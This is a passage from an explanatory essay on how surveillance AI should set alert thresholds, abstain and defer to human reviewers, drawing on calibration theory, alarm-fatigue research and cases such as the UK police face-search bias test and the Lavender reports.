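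Analysts can also mistake the guaranteed rate for the chance that an alert is right. Suppose that, in the watchlist example, the sets contain the correct label for 99% of targets and 99% of non-targets. They will still wrongly leave out "non-target" for about 1,000 people. An analyst who treated everyone whose set leaves out "non-target" as a confirmed target would nearly always be wrong, even though the sets met the guaranteed rate.

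Weighted conformal prediction handles changed inputs by giving each labelled case the weight *w*(*x*) described above and setting the cutoff from the weighted list. The guarantee then holds in the new conditions if the weights are right, the old data cover the new inputs and the meaning of the labels has not changed. A force with some labelled night footage could use this method when it extends a camera's hours, but not for a type of camera it has never tested or for people who have begun to disguise themselves.

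Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts as results come in. Let α be the error rate that the agency will accept, such as 10%, and let αₜ be the rate that the system uses to set its cutoff for case *t*. When the truth about that case arrives, the system updates the rate:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the set missed the truth and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. A miss lowers the rate, so the next sets are larger, and a run of correct sets gradually shrinks them. Adding up the updates shows that the average error over *T* cases differs from α by (α₁ − αₜ₊₁)/(γ*T*), taking the last rate at *t* = *T*. The rates can't go far outside the range from 0 to 1, so the difference shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate, however the data distribution shifts, even when people adapt.

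However, the method needs the correct answer for every case soon after each prediction, and surveillance seldom provides it. Ten months passed between the search that returned Dillon's name and the day prosecutors dropped the charges, and nobody ever learns the truth about most people who pass a camera without an alert. If the agency updates the system only with flagged cases, the guarantee covers only flagged cases. The guarantee also applies only to the long-run average, so a month of very cautious sets can offset a month of excessive errors without helping the people officers stopped because of those errors.

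## Setting thresholds and designing alerts

Whether a system should interrupt an officer depends on the harm at stake as well as the probability, even when the probability is well calibrated. A 20% chance that a parcel contains a bomb justifies a stronger response than a 20% chance that a bicycle is stolen. Designers can use decision theory to set the alert threshold according to how much harm false alarms and missed detections would each cause.

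### The cost of a false alert and the cost of a miss

Suppose a system either raises an alert or does not, and that correct decisions cost nothing. Let *p* be the probability that the case is a real target, *F* the cost of a false alert and *M* the cost of a miss. Raising an alert has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, because it does harm only if the person is not a target. Raising none has an expected cost of *pM*. The alert is the cheaper choice when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to

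*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a false alert carries a loss of 20 and a miss carries a loss of 100, the alert threshold is a probability of 20/120, or about 17%. At that probability there are five false alerts for each correct one, and their combined loss equals that of one miss. Only the ratio of the losses affects the threshold, so they can be measured in pounds, hours or a committee's rating of harm.

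The harm a false alert does depends on how people respond to it. In these invented figures, a miss always counts as 100 units of harm, and each response is compared with doing nothing.

| Response to an alert | Cost if the alert is false | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst looks at the picture | 1 | 1% |
| An officer stops the person | 20 | 17% |
| Armed police surround the person | 300 | 75% |

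A single threshold therefore can't suit every response. Referring doubtful cases to a person adds another option, with its own cost.

The people who choose alert thresholds rarely bear all the consequences of errors. Much of the harm from a false alert falls on the person police wrongly stop, while a miss may harm a future victim or embarrass the agency. A police force that considered only the time its officers lose to false alerts would set the threshold too low for everyone else.

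The simple rule also assumes that an alert about a real target always prevents a miss. If analysts read every alert but recognise only a share *r* of the real targets, the threshold becomes *F*/(*F* + *rM*). With *r* at one half and *F* and *M* unchanged, the threshold rises from 17% to about 29%, because alerts now prevent fewer misses.

A threshold sets the lowest score that triggers an alert, but published accuracy figures usually average over all alerts. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science research office, 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts (99.5%) from the Metropolitan Police's live cameras in 2024–25 were correct. Alerts that barely crossed the threshold may have been correct much less often.

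### When the probability is wrong

Suppose a system overstates the odds fourfold. A case that it puts at 17%, or odds of 1 to 5, really has odds of 1 to 20, a probability of just under 5%. Among 100 such cases, about 95 false alerts do 1,900 units of harm, while five prevented misses avert 500. An agency that followed the rule would do more harm than good by issuing alerts at that level, and would probably believe that its threshold was sound.

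If the system instead understates the odds fourfold, it raises no alert until the true probability reaches 44%. For a case with a true probability of 30%, the expected loss is then 30, whereas an alert would have reduced it to 14.

Errors far from the threshold do not change whether the system raises an alert. If it gives 95% to a case whose true probability is 60%, the officer should get an alert either way, though the inflated figure may lead the officer to respond more heavily than the evidence justifies. A team that can label only a few hundred cases should therefore choose many of them from near the threshold, where a small error can change the decision.

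A uniform error is easy to fix. If the system always overstates the odds fourfold, raising the alert threshold from 17% to 44% restores the right set of alerts. But if a stated 17% corresponds to a true probability of 30% at one camera and 5% at another, no single threshold works for both. A 17% threshold will suppress useful alerts at the first camera and produce harmful ones at the second.

### What false alerts do to the people who receive them

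The cost rule treats every alert separately, but people remember the previous ones. After many false alarms they may respond slowly or not at all, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect.

People usually adjust how often they respond to alarms according to how reliable the alarms are, rather than switching from answering all of them to answering none. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton found that about 90% of participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. About 10% responded to every alarm or to none.

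Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true leads to large losses, though it sounds reasonable. Suppose 25 of 100 alarms are true, the analyst can't tell which, and the loss is 20 for answering a false alarm and 100 for ignoring a true one. Answering every alarm loses 1,500 and ignoring every alarm loses 2,500. Answering a random quarter loses 2,250 on average, so matching gives up most of the benefit of answering them all.

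People ignore fewer alarms when they can check them against the underlying data. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four laboratory experiments with 256 participants. When participants could not check an alarm and no more than half of the alarms were true, most of them left a significant number unanswered. Access to the underlying data greatly reduced this, even when checking took more effort, though the workload from other tasks also affected the result. An analyst with the two photographs on screen and time to compare them is in a much better position than an officer who hears a tone while directing a crowd.

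The cry wolf effect is also weaker among some professionals than laboratory work with students suggests. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Christopher Wickens and colleagues studied 495 collision warnings at American air traffic control centres, about 45% of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored true ones or reacted more slowly. Controllers watch the aircraft themselves, and they had often changed an aircraft's course before the warning came. Most surveillance analysts see only what the software selects, so the laboratory results are probably a better guide for them.

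People also respond to the absence of an alert. In *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings* (2004), Joachim Meyer distinguished acting when an alert sounds (compliance) from relaxing when none does (reliance). His sense of "reliance" is narrower than the one in "appropriate reliance", which covers any use of a system's output. In principle, false alerts should reduce compliance, and misses should reduce reliance.

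In practice, false alerts reduce both compliance (acting on an alert) and reliance (trusting the system when it is silent). In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley gave 32 students a tracking task and a monitoring task with an automated aid. An aid prone to misses appeared to affect only reliance. An aid prone to false alarms reduced both and hurt overall performance more. Participants who had stopped believing the alarms apparently also stopped trusting the quiet periods and went back to checking for themselves.

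Surveillance may not correct overreliance in this way, because officers seldom discover a miss. In the earlier watchlist example, 99,891 of the 100,000 passers-by trigger no alert, and only one of them is a target. An officer who stops looking at faces once the cameras are running will almost never learn that this was a mistake. By contrast, officers learn of a false alert within minutes, when they face an annoyed member of the public. Operators could counter overreliance by showing officers what the system cannot currently detect, such as faces under hoods or anyone beyond the reach of the lighting.

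### One alarm, several grades, a queue or a list

A single alarm reduces every score to alarm or no alarm, so an officer hears the same tone for a probability of 18% as for 95%. A graded alarm, which researchers also call a likelihood alarm, keeps some of that difference by using two or more levels. Suppose the 109 alerts from the watchlist example split as follows.

| Alert | Targets | Non-targets | Share correct |
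|---|---|---|---|
| Single alarm | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| High grade | 7 | 3 | 70% |
| Low grade | 2 | 97 | 2% |

If a false stop costs 20 units and a miss costs 100, stopping everyone flagged by a single alarm would cost 2,000 in false stops and save 900 in misses, so officers would do better to ignore the alarm. Stopping only those with a high-grade alert costs 60 and saves 700. Raising the threshold on a single alarm would achieve the same, but the other two targets would then trigger no alert. With grades, someone can compare the pictures for the 99 low-grade alerts at one unit each, which costs 99 and could save up to 200.

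Robert Sorkin, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz tested the idea in 1988 in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*. Participants performed a tracking task while also judging from a display of four numbers whether a signal was present. A simulated monitoring system indicated how likely a signal was, using colours or synthetic speech. These likelihood alarms could improve how people divided their attention, without necessarily adding to the demands on it, and gave them information they used in their decisions.

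In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014), Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey compared graded alarms with single alarms. Participants again did two tasks at once, and some could check alerts against the raw data. With graded alarms, people reported more trust, complied more often and did better on both tasks. Being able to check improved decisions about the alerts with both designs, but it worsened performance on the other task only with single alarms. Performance was best when participants had both graded alarms and a way to check. The grades seem to have helped people decide which alerts to check.

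The evidence favours graded alerts, but it comes from simulations in which each grade's reliability stayed constant. If a "high" alert were right 70% of the time by day and 20% at night, analysts would learn to trust it too much or too little. They are also likely to ignore low-grade alerts when nearly all of them are false. An agency without the staff to check low-grade alerts should drop that grade, because an ignored warning still leaves a record that someone received it.

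Analysts usually triage messages from a queue ranked by classifier score. The ranking shows which messages are more likely to be threats, but not how likely, and the top message on a quiet day may have only a 1% chance of being one. The effective threshold also depends on staffing. If a team reads 200 messages a day and the volume doubles, some messages that it would have read the day before go unread, although the evidence in them is the same. Ranking is still sensible when time is short, but adding a calibrated probability to each message would let analysts stop early on quiet days and show managers how likely the unread messages are to be threats on busy ones.

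Candidate lists in face searches are queues too, usually with a limit on length and sometimes with a minimum score.

| Design | What the analyst can tell | What the analyst cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Single alarm | The score passed the threshold | By how much it passed |
| Graded alarm | Roughly how likely a target is | Differences within a grade |
| Ranked queue | Which cases scored higher | Whether even the top case is likely |
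| Candidate list without a cut-off | Which faces look most similar | Whether anyone on it is similar enough to matter |
| Candidate list with a cut-off | Which faces passed, or that none did | Who fell just below |

A cut-off is useful mainly because it allows a search to return an empty list. Without a cut-off, the list always includes a name, however weak the match. Showing scores beside the faces would restore more of the information the list leaves out, but it could bias the person comparing the faces.

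### Updating and withdrawing an alert

An alert reflects the evidence available when the system raised it. Suppose a detector gives a 20% probability that a student is holding a gun, or odds of 1 to 4. A second camera then provides a clear view, and what it shows is ten times as likely if the object is harmless as if it is a gun. The odds fall to 1 to 40 and the probability to about 2%. If the agency's threshold is 17%, the agency should withdraw the alert. Thirty more frames from the first camera would have added very little, because they show the same object from the same angle and the detector is likely to repeat the same mistake.

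A withdrawal works only if it reaches the people acting on the original alert. That did not happen at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, in October 2025. An Omnilert gun detection system flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student who had been holding an empty bag of crisps. Armed police handcuffed and searched him and found no weapon, as the BBC reported in *Armed police handcuff teen after AI mistakes crisp packet for gun in US*.

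People had reviewed the image before the police came. Omnilert told the BBC that its review team had verified the detection and passed it to the school district's safety team within seconds. According to the county police, reviewers found no threat, but the principal missed this and contacted the school's safety staff, who called the police. Omnilert said the process had worked as intended because it put rapid human verification first. That describes the detection and review reasonably well, but the process as a whole failed because the police were called about the alert after reviewers had found no threat.

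Such a system raises alerts on weak evidence because missing a gun is far worse than raising a false alarm. If a missed gun in a school is rated 10,000 on the scale used above and a false armed response is rated 300, the threshold for sending armed police is only about 3%. A person can check the picture quickly and rule out most false alerts, but this helps only if the result reaches whoever would call the police.

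A safer system would treat the alert as one record with a current status, so that anyone who opened it would see "cancelled" above the original picture. It would send the cancellation to everyone who received the alert, through the same channel and just as prominently, and ask them each to acknowledge it. If someone had already called the police, the system would prompt them to call again. The log should keep both messages, because deleting the alert would hide the error from anyone who later checked how often alerts were wrong.

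### The Police National Database

British police tried a stricter threshold for face searches in 2024 and dropped it within about a month. Forces across the UK can search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They make around 25,000 face searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test of the software. A trained operator compares the results by eye and passes any apparent match to an investigating officer, who must look for other evidence before acting.

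The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test. The laboratory ran the Cognitec algorithm that the database uses on the same volunteers and custody images as the Idemia algorithm. The custody images included roughly 30,000 from each of six groups defined by ethnicity and sex. In 3,513 searches the test database contained another photograph of the volunteer, and in 3,914 it did not.

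The true positive identification rate is the share of searches in the first set that return the right person. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches in the second set that return anyone above the threshold. With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. Thresholds produced a trade-off between two kinds of error, given here per 1,000 searches in each set.

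| Threshold | Person in the database, but missed | Person not in the database, but someone returned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 81 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 26 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 131 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 326 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 found fewer than one extra person per 100 searches but raised the false positive rate twelvefold. These figures are averages, and the results differed widely between groups.

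| Group | True positive rate at 0.9 | True positive rate at 0.8 | False positive rate at 0.9 | False positive rate at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 96.9% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| Asian men | 99.0% | 99.6% | 0.0% | 5.3% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 99.4% | 0.0% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| White women | 92.1% | 98.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| White men | 90.5% | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

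At a threshold of 0.8, almost one search in ten for a Black woman who was not in the database produced a false candidate. The rate also varied with age and was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41. Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated the false candidates, and with them the unequal risk of false suspicion, but the police would then fail to find people in some groups more often than in others. The algorithm missed 17% of Black men and only 1% of Asian men.

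The often-repeated comparison that Black women get false matches about 100 times as often as white women is imprecise. The test included 82 white women, with roughly ten searches per volunteer, so the 0.1% false match rate for white women represents about one search. The ratio could easily be 30 or 300. The gap is still clearly large, because the standard error on the rate for Black women is only 2.6 percentage points.

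False candidates mainly affect people in the database, because police may investigate them. Most wrong candidates belong to the same group as the person in the probe image. The National Physical Laboratory also found that a cut-off reduces the number of wrong candidates but spreads them less equally across groups. With equal numbers of searches for each group and no cut-off, Black women made up 20% of the wrong faces ranked first and white men 13%. With a cut-off of 0.7, the shares were 37% and 4%. But only 34% of searches then returned anyone, so the chance that a search ranked a Black woman first fell from 20% to about 13%, and the chance for a white man fell from 13% to about 1%. Comparing only the shares would hide the fact that the cut-off protected Black women, though less than it protected white men.

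*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports from internal documents that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. This greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches returning a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that a once-effective tactic now gave "results of limited benefit", and the council reversed the decision the following month.

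The complaint may be justified. Out of every 1,000 searches, 420 that would have produced a possible match no longer did. If each wrong result does 20 units of harm and each lost correct one does 100, the lower threshold was worth keeping if at least 70 of those 420 results, or one in six, contained the right person. Wilding and Boffey do not report how many did, so we can tell little from the fall in leads about how many useful ones were lost. Long candidate lists would also increase the harm from each wrong result.

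The laboratory test can't show how many true matches a higher threshold loses in operation. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 in the test lost about 7% of true matches, far less than the operational fall in possible matches. The difference is likely both because most of the results lost in operation were wrong and because real probe images, many of them from CCTV, score lower than photographs of volunteers. The real database is also about 100 times larger than the test one, which gives each search many more chances of a false match at the same threshold.

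The public learned of the problem more than a year after the reversal. Draft results had shown a potential bias in March 2024, according to a Home Office minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026, *Police*). Ministers heard of it in October 2024 and the final report arrived in April 2025, another minister told the House of Lords (Hanson, 2025, *Biometrics*). The Home Office published the report that December. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had heard about the bias only the week before, which it called disappointing (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025).

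The Home Office replied that it had acted on the findings by buying a replacement algorithm, and that police had reissued training and guidance on checking results. A spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that trained officers carefully review results before anyone takes further action. The department and the police chiefs would not disclose the current threshold, but the Home Office wrote that at the operational setting the algorithm finds a person who is in the database in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, that rate suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences in false matches are large.

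The defence therefore depends on the people who check the results. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, but nobody knows how many people police questioned because of a wrong match. The APCC (2025), the national association of elected police and crime commissioners, attributed the lack of known harm more to luck than to design.

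The police inspectorate examined the checks in 2026 and found them uneven. Some investigators did not know that a search result was intelligence rather than evidence, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on results, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Users had also searched with blurred pictures and pictures containing several faces. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a software vendor, reports that the inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. If the inspectors counted matches as the police chiefs had, searches were returning possible matches far more often than under the strict threshold, and more often than before it.

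The replacement, the Idemia algorithm, should make the trade-off much easier. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, its results were perfect for every group at any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981. At a threshold of 2,010, 5% of searches for people who weren't in the database still returned someone, and the rate was 8.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 2.8% for those over 41. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes the new algorithm as "without bias", which is true of the test photographs in the higher range of thresholds. Forces can adopt it from 2027.

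The threshold could still be changed under pressure. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test lets the police make later changes to the national settings as a matter of operational policy. The government has since promised a watchdog that could seek a court order to stop a force from using the technology. To judge a request for a lower threshold, the watchdog would need to know how many of the additional leads are correct for each group, on the pictures police actually use.

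### Rated suspects in Gaza

Some Israeli intelligence officers have described similar pressure to lower a cut-off, with far graver consequences. Yuval Abraham's *"Lavender": The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza*, published in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024, draws on interviews with six unnamed officers. They said that software called Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be a militant, and that at its peak it marked about 37,000 people as suspects.

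According to Abraham's sources, the number of suspects depended on the rating the army required and how broadly it defined a Hamas operative. One officer said commanders pressed for more targets, and that on days without enough, the army attacked people with lower ratings. A broader definition added police and civil defence workers. Officers also said they spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male.

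The Israeli military denied the central claim. In a statement the Guardian published the same day, it said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said the result was not a list of people it could attack. It said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful.

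The two accounts conflict on what the software did and how analysts used it, and outsiders cannot inspect the ratings. The officers said the army had checked a random sample of several hundred marked people and found the system right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 of them were not militants. But accuracy measured at one cut-off is not a reliable guide to accuracy at a lower one, because a lower cut-off adds the people for whom the evidence is weakest. The army would have had to check a new sample each time it moved the cut-off or changed the definition.

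## When the system should decline to answer

A system that must either alert or stay silent gives a verdict even when it has little basis for one. The alternative is to abstain, giving no verdict and usually referring the case to an analyst. A referral takes the analyst's time and delays the decision, so designers need a rule for when it is worthwhile.

### Chow's rule

In 1970, C. K. Chow published the best rule for when to abstain. In its simplest form, every error carries a penalty of 1 and every abstention a penalty of *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two categories. The system should answer "target" if the probability *p* of a target is above 1 − *c*, answer "non-target" if *p* is below *c*, and otherwise abstain.

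Errors in surveillance have unequal costs, but the system should still take the action with the lowest expected cost. We keep the earlier costs of *F* = 20 for a false alert and *M* = 100 for a miss, add *R* = 5 for a human review, and assume for now that the reviewer is always right.

| Action | Expected cost | Cost at *p* = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the case | *pM* | 30 |
| Raise an alert | (1 − *p*)*F* | 14 |
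| Refer to a person | *R* | 5 |

Clearing has a lower expected loss than referral when *p* < *R*/*M*, which is 5%, and alerting does when *p* > 1 − *R*/*F*, which is 75%. The system should therefore clear cases below 5%, alert above 75% and refer the rest. If the loss from a review, *R*, exceeded *FM*/(*F* + *M*), or about 16.7, referral would never be the best option, and the system would need only one threshold, alerting above 17% and clearing the rest.

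The rule can fail when the probability is wrong. Suppose the system gives 80% to a match whose true probability is 30%. Because 80% is above the 75% cut-off, the system raises an alert, with an expected loss of 14 compared with 5 for a review. Nobody checks the case first, because the rule refers only cases with middling probabilities. Chow's derivation assumes exact probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that Giorgio Fumera and colleagues found that the rule does badly when the estimates are far off, and that they proposed separate thresholds for each category. However, as with a single alert threshold, an error changes the decision only if it moves a case across a cut-off, here 5% or 75%.

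### Coverage and selective risk

Researchers call a classifier that can abstain a selective classifier, and they judge it by two numbers. Coverage is the share of cases it answers. Selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Raising the confidence that the system needs before it answers lowers coverage and should also lower selective risk. Plotting one against the other gives the risk-coverage curve. An invented test of 1,000 cases might give these points:

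| Cases answered | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk | Lowest possible risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 100 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 950 | 95% | 80 | 8.4% | 5.3% |
| 800 | 80% | 40 | 5.0% | 0% |
| 600 | 60% | 12 | 2.0% | 0% |

The last column shows a system that declines its 100 wrong answers before any right one. A system that declined cases at random would stay at about 10% throughout.

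*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) studied the gap between the real curve and the ideal one. On photographs in 100 categories, temperature scaling made three networks better calibrated but hardly narrowed the gap. Recalibration leaves the order of the cases almost unchanged, so at a given coverage the system declines nearly the same ones. Ensembles of five networks narrowed the gap most, because averaging reorders the cases. Calibration is still essential for Chow's rule, whose cut-offs are probabilities. An agency therefore needs a ranking that separates easy cases from hard ones and calibration good enough to put the cut-offs in the right places.

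A system that refers every case makes no errors, but testers should not reward it for avoiding them this way. *ShiftGuard* (2026) leaves selective risk undefined when the system answers nothing, and *Certify or Refuse* (2026) treats it as infinite. Selective risk is also misleading when targets are rare, as overall accuracy is. Suppose the watchlist system from the earlier example referred all 109 faces above its threshold and cleared the other 99,891. Its coverage would be 99.9% and its selective risk 0.001%, yet it would have missed one target in ten. Testers therefore need separate results for targets and non-targets.

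### Telling the analyst why

A probability of 40% can arise in very different ways, and each calls for a different next step.

| Reason for declining | Example | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is ambiguous | A sharp picture fits either of two brothers | Look for evidence other than the face |
| The input is unlike the training data | A new thermal camera, or unfamiliar slang | Disregard the score, judge the case afresh and have the system tested on such inputs |
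| The image is too poor to use | A face 14 pixels wide | Find another frame or camera, or end the search |

An analyst who sees only "referred for review" may choose the wrong next step. Another sharp photograph will not help if the system cannot tell two brothers apart, and a second opinion on a 14-pixel face would only be another guess. The system should therefore attach a reason code, a short standard label for why it declined. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that people need to understand why a model withheld a prediction as well as why it made one.

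A single confidence score cannot supply the code that explains why the system declined to answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that, in several language models, the signal that an answer may be wrong differs from the signal that a question has no answer. Asking the model to explain its uncertainty is also unreliable, because *EARS* (2026) reports that language models struggled to identify the cause of their uncertainty on a test called ConfuseBench.

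Measuring picture quality separately from the match is more promising. Software can measure blur and the number of pixels between the eyes before it compares any faces. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) describes HolUE, a method that combines the quality of the picture and the closeness of lookalikes in the database into one uncertainty score. The analyst then can't tell which of the two caused the uncertainty, which is what they most need to know. The system in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) labels strangers "Unknown" and reports separately the images in which it did not find exactly one face. Its 97.1% accuracy figure excludes those images, so a buyer should count them as declined cases when working out coverage.

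### Inputs unlike the training data

Out-of-distribution detection estimates whether an input differs from the data the system learned from. One simple detector flags any input for which the classifier gives no class a high probability. Another records the numbers that the network's inner layers compute for each training image, and flags a new image if its numbers are far from all of those recorded. Engineers might set the cut-off so that the detector wrongly flags 5% of familiar images.

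The first method is fundamentally flawed because a classifier trained only on cars and vans estimates which of the two an object resembles more, so it may give a horsebox a 99% probability of being a van. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes this kind of objection to most common detectors. It adds that ensembles get worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as the amount of familiar training data grows, presumably because their members' predictions become more alike.

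Detectors also confuse new kinds of object with familiar objects in new conditions. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) mixed altered pictures of familiar categories, such as sketches, with ordinary photographs of unfamiliar ones. Given one picture of each kind, most detectors would have picked out the unfamiliar category 50% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The study's own method reached 80%. An agency can't choose a detector from one such test alone, because *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found that the best detector changes from one kind of image to another.

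Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag changed conditions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* points out that many users would rather have a system that copes with mild changes. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) counters that some changes make an image unsuitable for the task, and that high-risk users need a warning about those. Both points apply to a street camera, where the system should keep working in light rain but refer the case when glare hides the face.

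No method can guarantee accurate answers on every input after an arbitrary change in conditions, but *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that guarantees are possible in theory if the system may decline some inputs. Ordinary confidence scores do not provide such guarantees. Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on artificially corrupted photographs and on tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data. The stronger the corruption, the further the results fell short of the ideal, because the classifiers still assigned high confidence to wrong answers. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) found that a confidence threshold can stop reflecting the information available to the system once visual evidence is missing.

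### Poor pictures and people who are not in the database

Face searches need one more reason code, for when the person does not appear to be in the database. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues, 2026) tested how well software can detect this by searching with mugshots of 2,123 people, with and without each person's older photographs in the database.

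A threshold set on sharp images accepted about 99% or more of the people who were in the database. When the researchers shrank the probe images to 14 by 14 pixels, the same threshold accepted fewer than 2% of them. It looked cautious because it also rejected everyone who was not in the database. But software that displayed "not in database" for every rejected search would have been wrong about nearly everyone who was in it. For images this poor, the software should display "image too poor to search" instead.

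The researchers' alternative runs ten separately trained networks and accepts a result only if all ten rank the same person first. With the smallest images, the networks agreed for 28% to 46% of people in the database, depending on the database, and for 2% to 3% of people who weren't in it. When the networks agreed on someone who was in the database, the match was correct at least 97% of the time. A threshold tuned with hindsight for each condition accepted more of the people in the database, but it misidentified 16% to 34% of those it accepted.

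Unanimity is still weaker evidence than it sounds when few of the people sought are in the database. In one database, the networks agreed for 33% of enrolled people and 1.6% of absent ones. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 searches were for enrolled people, the networks would agree in about 16 of those searches and about 15 of the searches for absent people. The test also covered only Black men, used artificially degraded mugshots, and searched databases of at most about 13,000 people. A larger database would give the networks more chances to agree on a lookalike.

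Where a database holds several photographs of each person, the ranks of the top match's other photographs can also help show whether the person being searched for is in the database. A stranger may rank first because of a similar expression or lighting, but the stranger's other photographs should then rank much lower. Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025), in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, trained a small network on the ranks of three of these other photographs. It worked on blurred pictures and on people in sunglasses, with similar accuracy across demographic groups, but it did not work with an older face recognition network.

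### Referring the cases that people handle better

Cases that are hard for software are often hard for people too, which undermines Chow's rule as stated above. Suppose the reviewer misses 30% of the targets and wrongly confirms 20% of the non-targets. The expected loss from a referral is then 5 + 30*p* + 4(1 − *p*), and the range worth referring shrinks from 5–75% to about 12–24%. Just above 24%, the system would follow the rule and send alerts even though three in four would be false, because the reviewer makes too many errors to justify a referral.

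Learning to defer trains the system to refer the cases that people handle better. Engineers collect cases with known answers and record what human reviewers decided about them. From these, the system learns to estimate its own chance of being right and the reviewer's, and it refers a case when the reviewer's advantage is large enough to justify a review. Suppose the system has a 70% chance of being right about both a sarcastic message and a blurred face. If reviewers are right about 95% of such messages but only 60% of such faces, the system should refer the message and keep the face, or ask for a better picture. A rule based only on the system's confidence would treat the two cases the same way.

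Training a system to defer requires human decisions, which are expensive to collect. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) avoids this training by using conformal sets to list the plausible answers, then choosing the expert best at telling them apart. When data were scarce, it outperformed the trained systems with 8.7% of the expert labels they needed. Reviewers also tire. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes a system that adjusts its referrals to a reviewer's recent record. It beat standard learning to defer on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech. Like adaptive conformal prediction, it needs the correct answers promptly, and police rarely get them that soon.

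Handing a case over can also waste information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) shows that learning to defer falls short when neither the person nor the machine can settle a case alone. The better design combines what each contributes, such as a strong face comparison from the software and the officer's knowledge that the man was in custody that day.

### Unequal referral

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) showed that abstention can widen the accuracy gap between groups while average accuracy rises. For example, if a system declines the 20 cases out of 100 in each of two groups about which it is least confident, its accuracy on the remaining 80 could rise for the group it already classified more accurately and stay flat or fall for the other.

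| | Right before | Wrong answers declined | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90 of 100 | 8 | 78 of 80 (97.5%) |
| Group B | 70 of 100 | 5 | 55 of 80 (69%) |

Overall accuracy rises from 80% to 83%, but accuracy for group B falls slightly because the model is confident in most of its errors on that group. This happens even though both groups have the same coverage, so equal coverage does not prove that the system is fair. The 2020 study found that abstention could still work well if the model was equally accurate for each group before it declined any cases.

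Coverage often differs as well. Uncertainty tends to concentrate in groups with little training data, according to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025). *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) proves that coverage is equal at every threshold only if confidence scores have the same distribution in each group. The gaps can be small, however. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) reports that a system that predicts pupils' answers declined 19% to 22% of cases for each gender, although it declined more for older pupils, probably because their questions were harder. Gaps can also be corrected. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) describes a way to adjust an existing classifier, using only unlabelled data, so that it meets chosen abstention rates and treats groups equally. Whether a force should equalise referrals depends on what a referral leads to, because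 a quick look at two photographs does little harm compared with stopping a person in the street while someone checks.

### Language models and questions without answers

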